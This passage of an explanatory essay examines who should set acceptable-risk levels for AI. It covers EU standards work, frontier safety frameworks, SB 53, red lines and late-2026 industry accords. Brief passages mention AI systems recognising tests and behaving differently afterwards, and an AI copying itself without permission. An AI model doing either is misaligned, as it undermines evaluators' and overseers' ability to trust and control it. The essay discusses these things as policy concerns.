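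Secrecy makes the problem worse. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the complaint, as summarized in the Ombudsman's September 2025 notice, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, standards bodies need not disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. The complainant also believed that the Commission had failed to ensure a balance of interests. In April 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho (2026), wrote to request a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness.

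Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), accepts that the Commission holds standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society. It also suggests ways to make the procedures more transparent. Two days later her office announced the request to the Commission in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request is only that the Commission use the means it has to encourage standards bodies to be more open. Publishing names and minutes would let outsiders see who argued for what, but providers would still decide what risk is acceptable.

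### The timetable

JTC 21 finished a draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry opened in May 2026. National standards bodies collect the comments, with deadlines of 30 June in Greece (ELOT, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), 1 July in Sweden (SIS, 2026) and 9 July in Finland (SFS, 2026). DIN issued an English edition in June and a German and English edition in the autumn, open for comment from 11 September to 11 November.

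No outcome appears to be public as of early December 2026. JTC 21 still has to deal with the comments before the draft can become a harmonised standard.

The quality-management standard is further along, though its status is unclear. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists it as EN 18286:2026, without the "pr" that marks a draft, while a catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* still lists it as a draft. Under the October 2025 text, a provider may use prEN 18228 "in whole or in part" for its risk management.

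The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The start date moves from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. If the Commission has not cited prEN 18228 by the time these duties apply, providers will have to show in some other way that their residual risk is acceptable.

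## Should anyone set levels or prohibitions for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and the systems built on them. Some researchers think that the companies developing these models should not also decide how much risk is acceptable. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. Developers gain from accepting more of that risk.
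3. In aviation and nuclear power, a public authority fixes the limit.
4. Without a shared limit, conformity with a standard does not show that a system is safe enough.

Some researchers conclude that someone other than the developer should set the limit. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose a maximum probability for each category of risk, and that developers have to show they stay below each maximum. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice.

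### How well the premises hold

Frontier AI can harm people who never agreed to the risk. If someone makes a biological weapon with a model's help, most of the victims will never have used the model. Cars and chemical plants also endanger people who didn't consent. Those people can't veto the risk, but their representatives have usually passed a law governing it. Such laws are harder to provide for frontier AI because a model can do harm in countries whose governments have no say over its developer, and a regulator in Washington is no more accountable to someone in Nairobi than the developer is.

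Developers gain from tolerating risk, since a release brings in revenue and keeps customers from going to a rival. The threat of lawsuits and new regulation after an accident also gives them reasons for caution, but these weaken relative to the harm as it grows. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, whether its model does $200 billion of damage or $20 trillion. Financial incentives alone would therefore make it too tolerant of the catastrophes that worry the critics most, although its executives may care about more than money.

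The claim about aviation and nuclear power is roughly right but oversimplified. The FAA's one-in-a-billion figure is guidance, and ONR's thresholds have no legal status. Regulators in both industries also deal with a fairly small number of designs, each with one main purpose, and have decades of operating records. A frontier model may have millions of users doing everything from homework to chemistry, and its developer may replace it within months. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, still finds essential lessons for AI in how these industries manage risk. The lessons about process probably apply to AI better than the specific numbers do.

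The best-supported premise is that conforming to a standard does not show that a system is safe. The two triage developers in the earlier example could hold the same certificate even if one's risk limit were four times the other's. A shared limit would only partly solve this, because a certificate would then show only that the developer's estimate of the risk fell below the limit.

The premises give good reason not to leave the final decision to the developer, but they don't establish that a regulator should choose a numerical risk level. A legislature could instead make developers liable for any harm regardless of fault and require them to insure against it, or a regulator could review limits that developers propose. A regulator may know less about a model than its developer does, and a government that sees AI as a race with another country may tolerate more risk than the company would.

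### What capability thresholds leave out

Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do. A company might decide to require stronger safeguards before selling a model that can help a biology graduate make a known pathogen. In their catalogue of unsolved problems, Ziosi and colleagues find that such thresholds reflect the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances that affect its likelihood. The same model is more dangerous if more people are trying to make weapons, or if laboratories stop screening orders for DNA. Capability thresholds also work poorly for some risks, such as those to fundamental rights, because performance tests may not reveal them.

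Many developers assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. This makes sense for a model that only repeats what is in any library. But developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each new model may add 10% to the risk from the best model already available, ten releases can raise the risk to 2.6 times its starting level without breaking the rule. A principle in European transport regulation avoids this problem by requiring that a new system pose no more risk than the existing state of the art.

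Developers also lack an agreed way to combine several risks. Wasil and colleagues offer eight illustrative limits, ranging from 1 in 100,000 for a major biological-weapons threat to 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. For a developer exactly at all eight limits, the chance of at least one of these events would be up to about 1 in 450. The limits don't specify a period, so they could apply to a year or to the lifetime of a model. It's also unclear whether ten developers would each get the full allowance.

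Adding up the probabilities treats an economic shock as equal to a loss of control over AI, which could mean human extinction. Weighting the risks would mean deciding how many lost jobs are as bad as one death. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks usually judge risks one at a time and either omit the overall judgement or leave it implicit. They also find it unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

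### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The main objection to external limits is that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. Experts have no accident record to draw on, so their guesses vary enormously. Wasil and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2023 put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25%. Even 10% is 10,000 times their illustrative limit for loss of control. Amodei's figure covers the whole industry and a broader set of events, but a regulator who believed it and applied anything like that limit would have to stop frontier development, while one who believed a skeptic might see nothing to restrict.

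A strict numerical limit also gives a developer a reason to pick the assumptions that produce a low estimate. With so little data, outsiders would struggle to prove the assumptions wrong.

Koessler and colleagues agree that risk estimates are too unreliable for risk thresholds to determine decisions directly. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds anyway, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Risk estimates would still inform each decision, and could play a larger role if they became more reliable.

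Suppose a society will accept at most an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack because of a particular model. Analysts believe that 20 groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The model may then add 1 in 200,000 to each group's chance:

20 × 1/200,000 = 1/10,000

The capability threshold is therefore a model that makes a group 50% more likely to succeed. Researchers can get some evidence of whether a model meets this threshold by giving volunteers harmless stand-in tasks and comparing the results of those who have the model with those who don't.

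The result depends heavily on the guess about the number of groups. If there were only two, the model could make each of them six times as likely to succeed before reaching the same limit. The method's results are still uncertain, but analysts can make their guesses before anyone has a finished model to sell, and write them down where others can dispute them.

This answer suits a company that wants to make better decisions. It's less helpful to a regulator, who would have trouble defending a fine based on a guess about the number of terrorist groups. But developers face the same uncertainty and release models anyway, so uncertainty isn't a reason to leave the level to them. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still considered it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

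### What developers choose when left to themselves

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had done so against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and who is responsible for the decisions. One researcher scored most of the criteria from 0 to 100%, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

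Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%. Scores for setting a risk tolerance were mostly below 10%, and only three companies did noticeably better:

| Company | Overall score | Score for setting a risk tolerance | Harm described in its framework | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
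| Meta | 21% | 22% | Catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from scams | Not stated |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | Not stated |

These frameworks show which outcomes each company wants to avoid, but not whether it would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing one. None of the 12 companies documented a process for choosing its tolerance.

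Some companies also tie their standards to those of their rivals. The version of Anthropic's policy in the study let the company lower its required safeguards if a competitor had a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little risk. Google DeepMind's newer framework also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. If every company has such a clause, one careless release can loosen the limits for all of them. But the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Both concerns favor a limit that applies to every company.

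The scores reflect the researchers' view of good practice and do not measure safety. All six researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes stricter risk management, and they took their criteria from a framework that three of them had helped write. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The study covers only published frameworks, so a company may be more careful than its score suggests, or may not keep its promises.

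SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on all of a company's public documents, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. Stelling and colleagues revised their text in 2026 to mention the third version of Anthropic's policy, but they did not rescore the policy. That version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

### Three attempts to narrow the choice

The Berkeley profile, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), adapts the AI RMF to general-purpose models. It turns NIST's request for a documented risk tolerance into advice to set unacceptable-risk thresholds. These should rule out any "substantial probability" of a severe or catastrophic outcome that the developer has not adequately mitigated. They should also reflect "broadly recognized notions of unacceptable risks", not just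 the developer's own tolerance, and may include a buffer for the worst plausible failure. The profile is voluntary, and the developer still sets the level and decides what counts as substantial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to risks such as deception and discrimination.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for accepting each large-scale risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with a model.

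Under the code, developers also have to leave a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues say it should allow for improvements after testing, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get around. Suppose a company will not release a model that completes 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 25%. The company should ask whether users could gain the other five percentage points with better prompts. Ziosi and colleagues say many developers leave out such a margin. The developer chooses the level, but the Commission enforces the duties behind it and can question the choice, which makes the code the strongest of the three constraints on a lax limit.

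California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. The law describes a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability, so the developer decides how much of that risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague, because a promise to keep a risk "acceptable" is much harder to break than a promise to keep it below 1 in 100,000.

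### Prohibitions without a probability

Supporters of red lines want to avoid arguing about probabilities. A rule that no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon applies whether the chance of an error is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. A developer also can't justify crossing a red line by citing a product's benefits or a rival's behavior. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter published in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions internationally.

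One objection is that red lines are hard to define. Barrett and colleagues quote a G7 code of conduct under which organizations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "facilitate terrorism". Few people would disagree with this, but it is unclear whether it rules out translation software, which terrorists can also use. A narrower rule might forbid AI systems from copying themselves without permission. Its drafters would have to decide whether that includes an agent that manages a company's servers and makes a routine backup that happens to contain its own files.

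Red lines about what a model can do are also hard to verify, and anyone checking compliance has to work with a probability even if the rule doesn't state one. If testers try 1,000 times to get forbidden instructions from a model and never succeed, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 in 1,000. Over a million attempts, that could mean up to about 3,000 successes. Wasil and colleagues add that AI systems can sometimes recognize a test, so good behavior during testing may not continue afterwards.

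A broad prohibition can also block useful work. Vaccine researchers need to know how viruses spread, and people who fix software have to find the same flaws criminals exploit. Lawmakers could allow exceptions for approved users, as they did for police in Article 5 of the AI Act, but someone would have to weigh the benefits again.

Red lines therefore work best for acts that have little legitimate use and that an inspector can observe. One example would be a ban on running an AI agent without a working way to shut it down, which resembles the chairlift rule about the backup brake. Red lines are a poor substitute for a limit on risk when the same skill produces both the harm and the benefit.

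### Shared limits in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

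Minimum standards could go further than ISO/IEC 42001 if they require particular controls from every company. An auditor could then fail a company for lacking one, instead of only checking that it follows its own rules. But requiring a control doesn't limit how much risk may remain once it is in place, and none of the announced commitments sets such a limit. The accord could still become more than self-regulation. President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

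OpenAI has proposed something closer to a shared capability threshold. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options.

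Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. Kaplan argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, so a model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

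A better measure might fix that problem. An agreement among developers would also remove the excuse that a rival has lower standards, if every serious rival joined. It would do less for people outside the companies, because the developers would still choose the limit.
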